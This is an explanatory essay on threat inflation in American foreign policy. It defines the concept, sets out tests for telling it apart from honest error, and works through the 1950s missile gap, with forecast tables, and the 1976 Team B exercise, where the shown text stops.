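# Threat inflation in foreign policy from the missile gap to Iraq, and what it says about claims of AI theft

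## What is threat inflation, and how does it differ from an honest mistake?

Scholars of international relations use "threat inflation" to mean raising alarm about a foreign danger beyond what the evidence supports. In 1948, for example, General Lucius Clay, the American military commander in Berlin, cabled Washington that war in Europe could come with "dramatic suddenness." He admitted years later that his superiors had solicited the warning. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to a war at the time. The Truman administration wanted Congress to fund a long contest with the Soviet Union, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg had reportedly urged the president to scare the public into supporting it.

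The Soviet Union was hostile and had a large army in the middle of Europe, so the danger in Clay's cable was real, but the cable overstated how near it was. In most disputed cases, the adversary is likewise real, but the evidence is too thin to support the claim made about it. The term "threat inflation" came into popular use only after 2001, with the Bush administration's war on terrorism and its campaign for an invasion of Iraq, and arguments about Iraq still influence much of the scholarship.

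### The definition, part by part

The usual definition of threat inflation comes from Thrall and Cramer's (2009) introduction to *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume of essays on American policy after the September 11 attacks. They define it as an effort by elites to raise concern about a threat beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify."

Elites are people whose position gives them an audience: presidents, legislators, senior officials, and the experts whom others consult. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, counts at least ten members of Congress who cited a book by Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, in explaining their support for war in Iraq. Restricting threat inflation to elites also excludes panics that spread through a population without anyone at the top pushing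 them. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, complains that loose use of the term mixes such panics with deliberate campaigns.

Threat inflation involves trying to alarm other people. A minister who privately misjudges a rival has made an error, but he inflates the threat only when he sets out to alarm others with it. His audience can be other officials rather than the general public. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said that the purpose of NSC 68, a secret 1950 strategy paper on the Soviet Union, was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president's decisions would be carried out. A campaign that persuades nobody still fits the definition.

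Scope is how much a danger threatens, and whom, and urgency is how soon. Officials can easily exaggerate one without the other. When Truman asked in 1947 for money to help Greece and Turkey against communist movements, he widened the scope by speaking of communism across the globe. Clay's cable made the danger seem more urgent. An official can describe the size of a foreign arsenal correctly and still mislead people by telling them they have only months to act.

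Disinterested analysis is the judgment that someone with the same evidence and no stake in the answer would reach. The definition of threat inflation depends on this standard. If a disinterested analyst would have drawn the same wrong conclusion, the people who drew it made an honest mistake, however bad the consequences. A warning with no evidence behind it is inflated even if it happens to come true. The opposite error, a missed threat, is underrating a real danger or failing to see it.

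### Who is disinterested?

Such an analyst is hard to find. Officials want their policies adopted, and armed services want budgets. Critics have commitments too. A think tank that favors a smaller military role abroad, for example, has reasons to find foreign dangers small. A chapter on the politics of alarm, which the Cato Institute also published, suggests that academics are too fond of blaming bad policy on misperception, because if leaders merely misperceive threats, professors are the ones who can correct them. Thrall and Cramer offer their definition as a baseline for comparing explanations, and report that many scholars, including several of their own contributors, find it imperfect.

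Hindsight causes a separate difficulty. Realists, who explain the conduct of states mainly by power and the lack of any authority above them, emphasize it most. As Thrall and Cramer summarize the realist case, assessments of a threat always vary widely, several readings of the same evidence are usually plausible, and nobody can say with confidence at the time which readings are too extreme. Once events show which estimates were wrong, their makers seem as if they ought to have known. This is a good objection to inferring inflation from the outcome alone, but it is weaker where documents show what evidence the analysts had.

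Kaufmann grants that threat assessment normally involves some ambiguity, so he uses a range of estimates instead of a single correct one. He counts a claim as inflated when it goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible, and he calls a cautious estimate near the top of the range "ordinary conservatism." He also lists three signs of inflation that an observer can look for without first finding a neutral expert: worst-case assertions on many largely unrelated questions, double standards in judging intelligence, and circular argument.

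The first of these signs rests on a statistical argument. If an honest analyst is equally likely to err high or low, all six errors on six unrelated questions will be high about once in 64 tries, so a long run of alarming answers needs some other explanation. The argument is weaker when the questions are related, because a single belief, such as that a certain regime always hides what it has, can push all six estimates upward without any dishonesty.

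Kaufmann says his range is equivalent to an earlier definition by the political scientist Jack Snyder, who wrote of claims that would lose credibility under "rigorous, disinterested, public evaluation." Snyder's wording is helpful because it calls for a disinterested process, which doesn't require anyone to be perfectly neutral. Interested parties who must show each other their evidence may get closer to a fair judgment than any one of them would alone.

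### Four ways to overstate a danger

Writers disagree about whether threat inflation requires bad faith. Rosenberg reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for officials who sincerely believe that a danger is massive and appeal to fear to get action. The Cato chapter counts any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker lies. Rosenberg's distinction is morally clearer, but she concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing an actor's intentions. Thrall and Cramer's wording lets historians avoid guessing at intentions, but it puts zealots and liars in one category. Four cases, some in that category and some just outside it, need separate names.

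American intelligence assessments before the 1991 Gulf War were an honest overestimate. In late 1990 they forecast a war of at least six months with many casualties, but the ground fighting ended in days. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, quotes a former staffer who blamed missing information, saying for example that nobody had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the United States would use stealth aircraft. The forecasters had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and their forecast worked against the president's policy. Yet most of the senators who had relied on it to vote against the war felt "sandbagged," which shows how easily people misled by an honest mistake can believe they were deceived.

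A speaker with a motivated bias believes the claim, but for a reason that has little to do with evidence. Thrall and Cramer describe such biases as ways of protecting one's ego or justifying a past decision. Their chapter gives the example of a president who has called terrorism a threat to the nation's existence and would find it painful to accept evidence that it was not.

Selective presentation uses true statements chosen so that together they mislead. In the Cato chapter's example, a friend warns a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches. The friend tells her true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies but leaves out how likely an avalanche is where she is skiing.

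A claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. By the Cato essay's account, Vice President Dick Cheney came close to lying in December 2001. He called a report that the lead September 11 hijacker had met Iraqi intelligence officials in Prague "pretty well confirmed," although the CIA had concluded that no such meeting occurred. The essay says that the administration's misdirection at times "bordered on outright deception," but does not call it a lie. To show that Cheney lied, one would need evidence of what he himself knew and believed that day.

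Of the four, only the honest overestimate falls clearly outside Thrall and Cramer's definition. Motivated bias falls inside it, since a disinterested analyst by definition lacks that motive. Proof that someone was sincere therefore does not rule out threat inflation.

### Three tests

Historians seldom find a confession, so they need questions that documents can answer.

One test is whether the claim went beyond the evidence available at the time, leaving out anything people learned later. Kaufmann applies it to Iraq, arguing that the information needed to debunk nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. The test works well where the record is full, but where evidence was scarce, a wide range of estimates was plausible and the realist objection keeps most of its strength.

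Selective presentation and lying can be detected by checking whether officials claimed more in public than they or their analysts believed in private. An official who privately doubts his own claim is deceiving people. An official who believes the claim while his analysts doubt it may be sincere, but he has hidden the experts' disagreement from his audience. Memos that merely urge alarm are weaker evidence of deception than they seem. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary during the Iraq War, told his staff to "keep elevating the threat," which shows that he wanted to persuade people, but he might have wanted that even if he believed every word.

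A sincere believer passes that comparison, because he says the same thing in both places. The useful test for him is whether anyone looked for contrary evidence, and whether it changed the claim. Kaufmann describes a circular argument that fails this test, because no discovery could lower an estimate built on it. He writes that administration officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

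The tests also clarify what scholars of the Iraq case disagree about. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist who reviewed Thrall and Cramer's volume in 2011, contrasts two of its contributors. Kaufmann argues that officials chose intelligence that was politically useful. Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of misperception, argues that almost everyone read scattered and ambiguous evidence the same way because Hussein's record made that reading plausible. If Kaufmann is right, officials' public statements should go further than what analysts wrote in private. If Jervis is right, the two should roughly match, and the error should come from not looking for contrary evidence. Kreps also cautions that scholars who reason from Iraq alone may overestimate how common threat inflation is.

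### National Intelligence Estimates

All three tests are easier to apply when analysts wrote down their judgment before anyone knew the answer. In the United States, the most formal record of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question and records any dissents.

The Congressional Research Service describes how intelligence estimates are now produced. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference that define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review it line by line and, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, assign a confidence level to each key judgment. The agency heads approve the result, which goes to the president, senior policymakers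 and the two congressional intelligence committees. During the Cold War, the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA, issued the estimates as his own. The heads of the other agencies could dissent but not outvote him.

An agency that disagrees with the majority view in an intelligence estimate usually says so in a footnote. Other agencies may join it, according to a 2005 Los Angeles Times column, but colleagues regard the practice as bad manners. The office that produced the estimates in the early Cold War also usually pushed for agreement and used footnotes to record the differences it could not reconcile, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. Given this pressure to agree, a footnote is strong evidence that informed people saw the matter differently at the time, though the absence of one is only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

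Intelligence estimates are a good but imperfect standard for disinterested analysis. The Congressional Research Service warns that agency perspectives can shape their conclusions, especially when a judgment about a foreign threat affects the size and makeup of American forces. An air force that wants more missiles, for example, has a reason to estimate that the other side has many. Estimates also describe only foreign developments, so an estimate of Soviet missiles does not by itself show which side is ahead. When the government publishes a short summary of a secret estimate, the summary leaves out some of the nuance.

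### Capability and intention

Analysts try to separate an adversary's capability, or what it could do, from its intention, or what it plans to do. Public argument about threats often confuses the two. U.S. intelligence agencies addressed both in a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program. They judged with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop such weapons. Quoting either judgment alone could misrepresent the estimate.

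Evidence of a rival's capabilities differs from evidence of its intentions. A camera may catch missiles and factories even if a government hides them well, but a plan may exist only in the minds of a few people, who can change it overnight. Realists conclude that leaders who cannot be certain of a rival's intentions will often feel compelled to prepare for the worst that its capabilities allow. But a state may also hold a weapon that it has strong reasons not to use. Condoleezza Rice, later George W. Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that if Iraq acquired weapons of mass destruction, they would be "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration."

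The same distinction applies to Clay's cable. Soviet forces could have attacked Western Europe in 1948, and the cable warned as if they might be about to. Jervis has since written that the Soviet archives "have yet to reveal any serious plans" for unprovoked aggression there. Clay could not have read those archives, so they can't be held against him. But his superiors can be faulted for asking him for the warning, because the request dates from 1948 and had nothing to do with what Soviet forces were doing.

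## Why did Americans believe in a missile gap that did not exist?

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials, senators and journalists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap." ICBMs could carry nuclear warheads, and no defense against them existed. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

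American intelligence knew a good deal about the Soviet missile because it could track test flights, but it had almost no evidence of how many the Soviets were building or where they were putting them. Analysts estimated the numbers from mistaken assumptions about Soviet factories and aims.

### A number left over from the bombers

The missile forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers flying past in three formations. Air Force intelligence assumed the factory had built about twice that many, and the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft around the reviewing stand in different formations.

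Economists at the CIA found the error by reading tail numbers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the episode by Bird and Bird, excerpts an account from the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear strategy. The economists saw Bison bombers with numbers ending in 10 through 14 and 20 through 24, but none ending in 15 through 19 or 25 through 29. The factory was therefore building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also had a stake in the estimate, since a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

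On August 26, 1957, Moscow announced its first successful ICBM test, and on October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. U.S. intelligence agencies dropped their high forecast of Soviet bombers but still believed that Moscow wanted a force big enough to cripple the United States. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially kept its figure of 500 but applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

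In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate from December of that year that is now declassified, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They judged that the Soviets could probably have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a CIA briefing paper from the following day, shows that the agencies had just changed the date for the first ten from 1960 or 1961 to this earlier one.

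The drafters chose the figure of 500 without evidence of Soviet plans, explaining in a footnote that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles. They kept the figure in August 1958, when they wrote that the Soviets had the capacity to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. In the same paragraph they admitted they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. Another footnote, in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, says that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles."

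The estimates were secret, but parts of them leaked. The forecast of 500 Soviet missiles looked terrifying when compared with American plans for 24 Atlas missiles, the first American ICBMs, by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist who had worked on the estimates. He noted that the agencies had neither compared the two forces nor published their forecasts. Critics and defenders of the Eisenhower administration made the comparison themselves, using whatever conclusions had reached them.

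### Six test flights

By the summer of 1958, the evidence contradicted the forecast that the Soviets would have a hundred ICBMs by 1960. They had fired only six and had stopped testing for a time. Thomas Lanphier, a war hero who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, knew from his company's experience that a missile needs at least 20 tests before anyone can rely on it. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, rather than that the forecast was too high.

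Lanphier took this to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat from Missouri who had been secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president. On August 6, 1958, they went to see Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. Dulles asked an interagency committee under an Air Force colonel to look for the missing tests, and it found none. One theory was that Lanphier's informants in Air Force intelligence were counting tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could detect. Symington was not persuaded, and on August 29 he handed Eisenhower a letter saying that the intelligence community was wrong and was misleading the president.

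Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that people at the top of the agency knew, but he did not explain what he meant. The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and nobody in Congress knew that it existed. Eisenhower had also asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what became of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had rested on a chain of false assumptions about production. Kaplan writes that after this the president felt secure in resisting alarm about a new gap.

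Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the alarm. On February 5, 1959, during his campaign to force the Western powers out of Berlin, he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." He was bluffing, but the CIA accepted the claim of mass production as fact in a paper of June 1959, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a classified history later written by two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter. Such bluffs are awkward cases for the study of threat inflation, because an analyst who believes them overstates the danger while relying on the best available source.

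That August a panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence. In November 1958 it had expected 20 to 30 further tests by July, but the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and that the Soviets would deploy only ten missiles in the near term. It still thought they could have as many as 400 to 500 by late 1962.

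### Forecasting missiles nobody had seen

The National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 forecast launchers as well as missiles, because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. It was also the first to predict the force that the Soviets would probably build. The State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* shows how the analysts reached their numbers.

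The analysts first calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be nearly certain of severely damaging the Strategic Air Command (SAC) bases, which held the American nuclear bombers. They then asked whether Moscow would pay for such a force. Building it in time would take a crash program, and they saw no sign of one. Even if the Soviets built it, American bombers already in the air and missile submarines at sea could strike back. So the analysts judged that Soviet leaders would want a smaller force, enough to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed near, and estimated 140 to 200 launchers. The low end corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to the output of two, according to Parkinson and Potter. The calculation used no sightings of operational missiles because nobody had any.

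The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, dissented because he believed Moscow's goal was "decisive military superiority." He therefore expected the Soviets to keep building, reaching 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. The majority expected 350 to 450 in 1963. Walsh did not claim that the Soviets were running a crash program, and his figure for mid-1961, 185 launchers, fell inside the majority's range.

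Senators saw the lower forecast as a trick. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, had testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. At a closed hearing on January 29, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles insisted that the new numbers also reflected better evidence. Both men had a point. The earlier figures estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build and the new ones how many they would build, so the two were never comparable. But the forecast had dropped when its definition changed, and in an election year, which gave senators reason to be suspicious.

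When the hearing turned to Soviet launch failures, Symington asked Dulles whether he did not know the answer or did not want to give it. Dulles said the sources were sensitive, then added that in any case the agency learned little about failures on the launch pad.

Dulles was angry about the hearing and ordered a new search for the missiles. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported that analysts had not yet identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites but guarded it so closely that the interagency committee had to request the evidence in writing. By April a working group had sorted about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated none as probable and four as possible, and rated most of the rest doubtful or negative.

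Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor then asked what a large program would look like from outside. They estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but they saw no sign of such an effort. They could explain the missing launch sites, because the U-2 had not covered large parts of the country, but not the missing workers and factories. The agencies still followed the rule, as Stoertz summarized it, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment.

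On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected missile sites, and the flights ended. In August the intelligence agencies gave up on a common forecast and described three possible Soviet programs instead. Dulles chose the one with 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force the one with 700, and the Army and Navy the one with 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes. In one of them, reproduced in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation." He was right, although even the Army's figure of 200 was more than twice the true number.

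Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, later explained why they included numbers. He wrote in a February 1961 note that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. The agencies could have waited if the weapon had been less important, but the ICBM was too dangerous, he wrote, for them to have "the option whether or not to talk in numbers."

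### The campaign of 1960

John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. He and other senators, including Symington, Johnson and Henry Jackson, had backed Air Force generals against the administration's defense policy. The president, Dulles and two defense secretaries had said there would be no gap, and the critics concluded that these men were fools or were deceiving the country.

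Most of the critics had heard only one side of the dispute. According to Kaplan, Symington and the Democrats who followed him relied on Air Force figures and did not know how widely the agencies disagreed. Outside experts at RAND, a research corporation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. They tested their conclusions about the vulnerability of American bombers by assuming attacks with as few as 150 Soviet missiles, a number they thought low enough to leave a generous margin for error. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50.

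Eisenhower could have published more evidence against the missile gap, though less than people often suppose. The U-2 had photographed the test ranges well, but it had not flown over most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, and Eisenhower had halted the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. Analysts who had seen every photograph were still forecasting well over a hundred launchers. Eisenhower's confidence that there was no gap was sound, but it came at least as much from the earlier false alarm over a bomber gap as from the photographs.

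Dulles briefed Kennedy in July 1960 and again in September. Whatever he told him, the official estimates that summer were alarming. In July the National Intelligence Estimate in force still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, more than twice the number of Atlas missiles the United States planned for that year. By September Dulles had endorsed a forecast of 400 by mid-1963. Kennedy would have learned from a complete and candid briefing that the agencies were deeply divided, but not that the gap was a myth.

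### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the United States recovered film from Corona, its first photographic satellite. That mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were coarse, and analysts needed months to learn what a Soviet missile base looked like from orbit.

In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Analysts worked out from unusual flights into the area and later test launches that a second generation of ICBMs was on the way. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent.

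The intelligence agencies lowered their estimates of the Soviet ICBM force in steps during 1961. In a May briefing note, the CIA put the mid-year force at 50 to 100 launchers, but conceded that a rigid reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The agencies used the same range in the June NIE. Over the summer, satellite pictures showed the first ICBM bases under construction, with pads that matched one of the launch areas at Tyuratam. On September 21 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and would add few in the coming months. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the gap, reported the new judgment in the *Washington Post*.

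The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets had, according to later analysis reported by Parkinson and Potter. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts count missiles, and the later ones count launchers. "Main forecast" means the majority's figure, except in August 1960, when it means Dulles's own.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Later found |
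|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | no separate figure | 4 in 1960, 38 in 1962 |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | no separate figure | 4 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | no separate figure | 4 in 1961, 38 in 1962 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
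| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The Soviets had so few ICBMs because their first, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate support equipment, and burned a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller replacement. The Americans had taken continued testing of the SS-6 as a sign that the Soviets would soon deploy it in large numbers, but it was also an excellent rocket for launching satellites.

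By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap in missiles favored the United States.

### The same evidence in London

British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar and perhaps identical raw material. But its estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe more than America, were relatively poor for most of the period.

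American intelligence agencies had tracked about two flights a month of the Soviet 700-mile missile since 1955, and their estimate of the medium-range force proved about right when photographs arrived. The State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reports about 50 fixed sites between the Baltic and southern Ukraine and keeps the agencies' June estimate of 250 to 300 launchers nearly unchanged. The agencies had wrongly expected mobile units, but the Soviets had built permanent pads.

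Historians trace the difference between the American and British estimates mainly to assumptions, along with a degree of conservatism in both intelligence services. The assumptions mattered most where the evidence was thinnest. An American analyst who began by asking how many missiles it would take to destroy SAC's bases was bound to arrive at a large number, and there was no evidence on deployment that could lower it. The British drew a better conclusion from similar intelligence, so the Americans could have reached a different figure from the evidence they had. But the British failed on shorter-range missiles, so it is hard to argue that their analysts were simply more disinterested. Each country's assumptions happened to suit one kind of missile better than the other.

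### Did anyone inflate the threat?

On the three tests of evidence, candor and openness to contrary findings, the analysts, the Air Force and the candidates each come out differently.

The intelligence analysts' forecasts went further than the evidence required, since the Army, the Navy and the British all found lower estimates plausible. But the analysts called their own figures arbitrary in 1957 and 1958, stated in 1960 that they could not positively identify an operational site, and printed every dissent. CIA director Allen Dulles gave the Senate the same numbers his analysts had written down. He set about 30 analysts to work on the problem in 1960, and within a few months of the first good pictures the agencies cut their estimate by about three-quarters. The analysts' worst fault was refusing to count two years of failed searches as evidence. Their overestimate was honest and they were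 not trying to alarm anyone, and for both reasons it falls outside the definition of threat inflation.

Air Force generals claimed in public that the Soviets could destroy America's ability to retaliate. The Air Force's intelligence chief wrote much the same in secret documents, so there is little sign of lying. But the Air Force handled contrary evidence badly. When searches found no missiles, it concluded that the searches had missed them. In September 1961, when it had satellite pictures, it still claimed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. One of its reasons, according to the fuller State Department text, was that "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Kaufmann found the same circular argument in the case for war with Iraq.

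Some officers at SAC went further. Kaplan describes briefings there that placed Soviet missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not refute.

The Air Force had a budget motive to exaggerate the Soviet missile force, but a service's motives are a poor guide to whether its estimate was wrong. The Army and Navy had just as strong a motive to estimate low, since a smaller threat would leave more money for them. Many people at the CIA and in the Air Force dismissed the low estimates partly for that reason, but in June 1961 the Army and Navy correctly put the current Soviet force at "a few."

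Candidates who warned in 1960 of a coming missile gap were not going beyond the official forecast for 1961. But missiles were only part of each country's nuclear force, so comparing missiles alone made the danger look greater than it was. In the same February 1960 estimate that forecast 140 to 200 launchers, the agencies judged that Soviet leaders probably saw no way to prevent the nuclear devastation of their own country. In the candidates' defense, bombers on the ground were vulnerable. Dulles forecast in the August 1960 NIE that the Soviets would be able to damage most of SAC's base system severely by late 1961.

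Symington does worst on contrary evidence. He took his doubts to Dulles, who had them checked, but Symington didn't change his claims after hearing the answer. Although he had been an unusually well-informed senator, he kept trusting friends in the Air Force over the finding of a committee led by an Air Force colonel.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the gap. Those who think he did can point to the official forecasts, which stayed high through the election, and to the Air Force's influence on what senators heard. Those who doubt him stress that the issue was politically useful and that many senior officials had denied the gap before he was briefed. In the spring of 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of how the missile gap had come about. He had little reason to commission such a study if he had knowingly invented the issue, although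 he might have wanted a defense ready for the next campaign.

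## What did Team B conclude in 1976, and was it right?

American intelligence agencies forecast far too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and too few in the mid-1960s. By 1975 some of President Gerald Ford's advisers believed the agencies were still underrating the Soviet Union, and the next year they persuaded the CIA to let outside experts, who became known as Team B, write rival assessments from the same secret evidence. Team B's most controversial panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war and might think they could achieve this.

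Team B was right to criticize the method of American analysts, who had often assumed that the Soviets thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. But its claims about Soviet weapons and their purpose were mostly wrong where later evidence allows a check. Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American intelligence came to believe, and Soviet planners were mainly trying to make sure that enough missiles would survive an attack to strike back.

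### An outside check

The idea for Team B came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence work for the president. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the public summary of a longer classified report, describes what followed. In August 1975 the board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford a "competitive analysis" of Soviet strength. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, replied with the unanimous support of the agency heads that the board should first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed,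 and by June he and the board had settled the ground rules.

The exercise concerned NIE 11-3/8, the yearly estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war. Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat on the committee, wrote that this one document could affect tens of billions of dollars in defense spending.

Three panels of outsiders took part. One studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, another studied how well Soviet air defenses could stop low-flying bombers, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives, meaning what the Soviets wanted their nuclear forces for. The agencies' own analysts became "Team A," although they were writing the regular 1976 estimate, which they had already begun and which covered much more than these three topics.

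Members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing all three panels. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the one on Soviet objectives. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired Army general; Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 in 1950; and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official and later deputy secretary of defense during the invasion of Iraq. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B's top-secret report, states that the organizers deliberately picked experts who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The organizers asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied, but they asked no panel to make the case that those aims were less ambitious.

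Team B settled on its main criticism of the official estimate before its members began work on the evidence together. At its first meeting, on August 18, the panel agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive, and that its own product would be a "lawyer's brief," according to minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). The library of documents that Pipes had requested would not be ready for another five days. However, the members were veterans of the subject who probably knew earlier estimates well, and Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican who defended them, denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data.

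### From weapons to motives

Team B began its argument with how American intelligence collected evidence. Satellites and listening stations revealed much about Soviet weapons but little about why the Soviets wanted them, so analysts studied each missile closely and seldom discussed its purpose. But nobody can interpret a weapons program without some idea of its purpose, Team B argued, so the analysts were relying on an unexamined assumption that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would want in their place. The panel called this "mirror-imaging" and thought it perhaps the gravest single cause of error in the estimates.

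The panel's main example was nuclear war. American strategy then relied on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other in reply. A government that accepts this doctrine needs enough weapons to retaliate and has little reason to build many more. The panel thought American analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders accepted it too, and so had expected them to stop building once they caught up with the United States. It quoted a 1972 estimate in which the agencies said Moscow had concluded that clear superiority was not then feasible, and complained that they gave no evidence.

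The panel then gave its view of Soviet aims, relying heavily on Soviet history, military writings and party leaders' statements. In the panel's account, Soviet doctrine followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as an extension of politics, and treated nuclear weapons as one means of coercion among many. Soviet leaders had toyed with the Western view of deterrence under Khrushchev, the panel wrote, but in the 1960s they decided that a nuclear war could be fought and won.

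Team B took the Soviet buildup as confirmation that Soviet leaders did not think nuclear war was suicide, because the preparations would otherwise make no sense. The Soviets were deploying new missiles, had built over 700 facilities to withstand nuclear attack, and were spending the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year on civil defense. The panel warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, and that within ten years the Soviets might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

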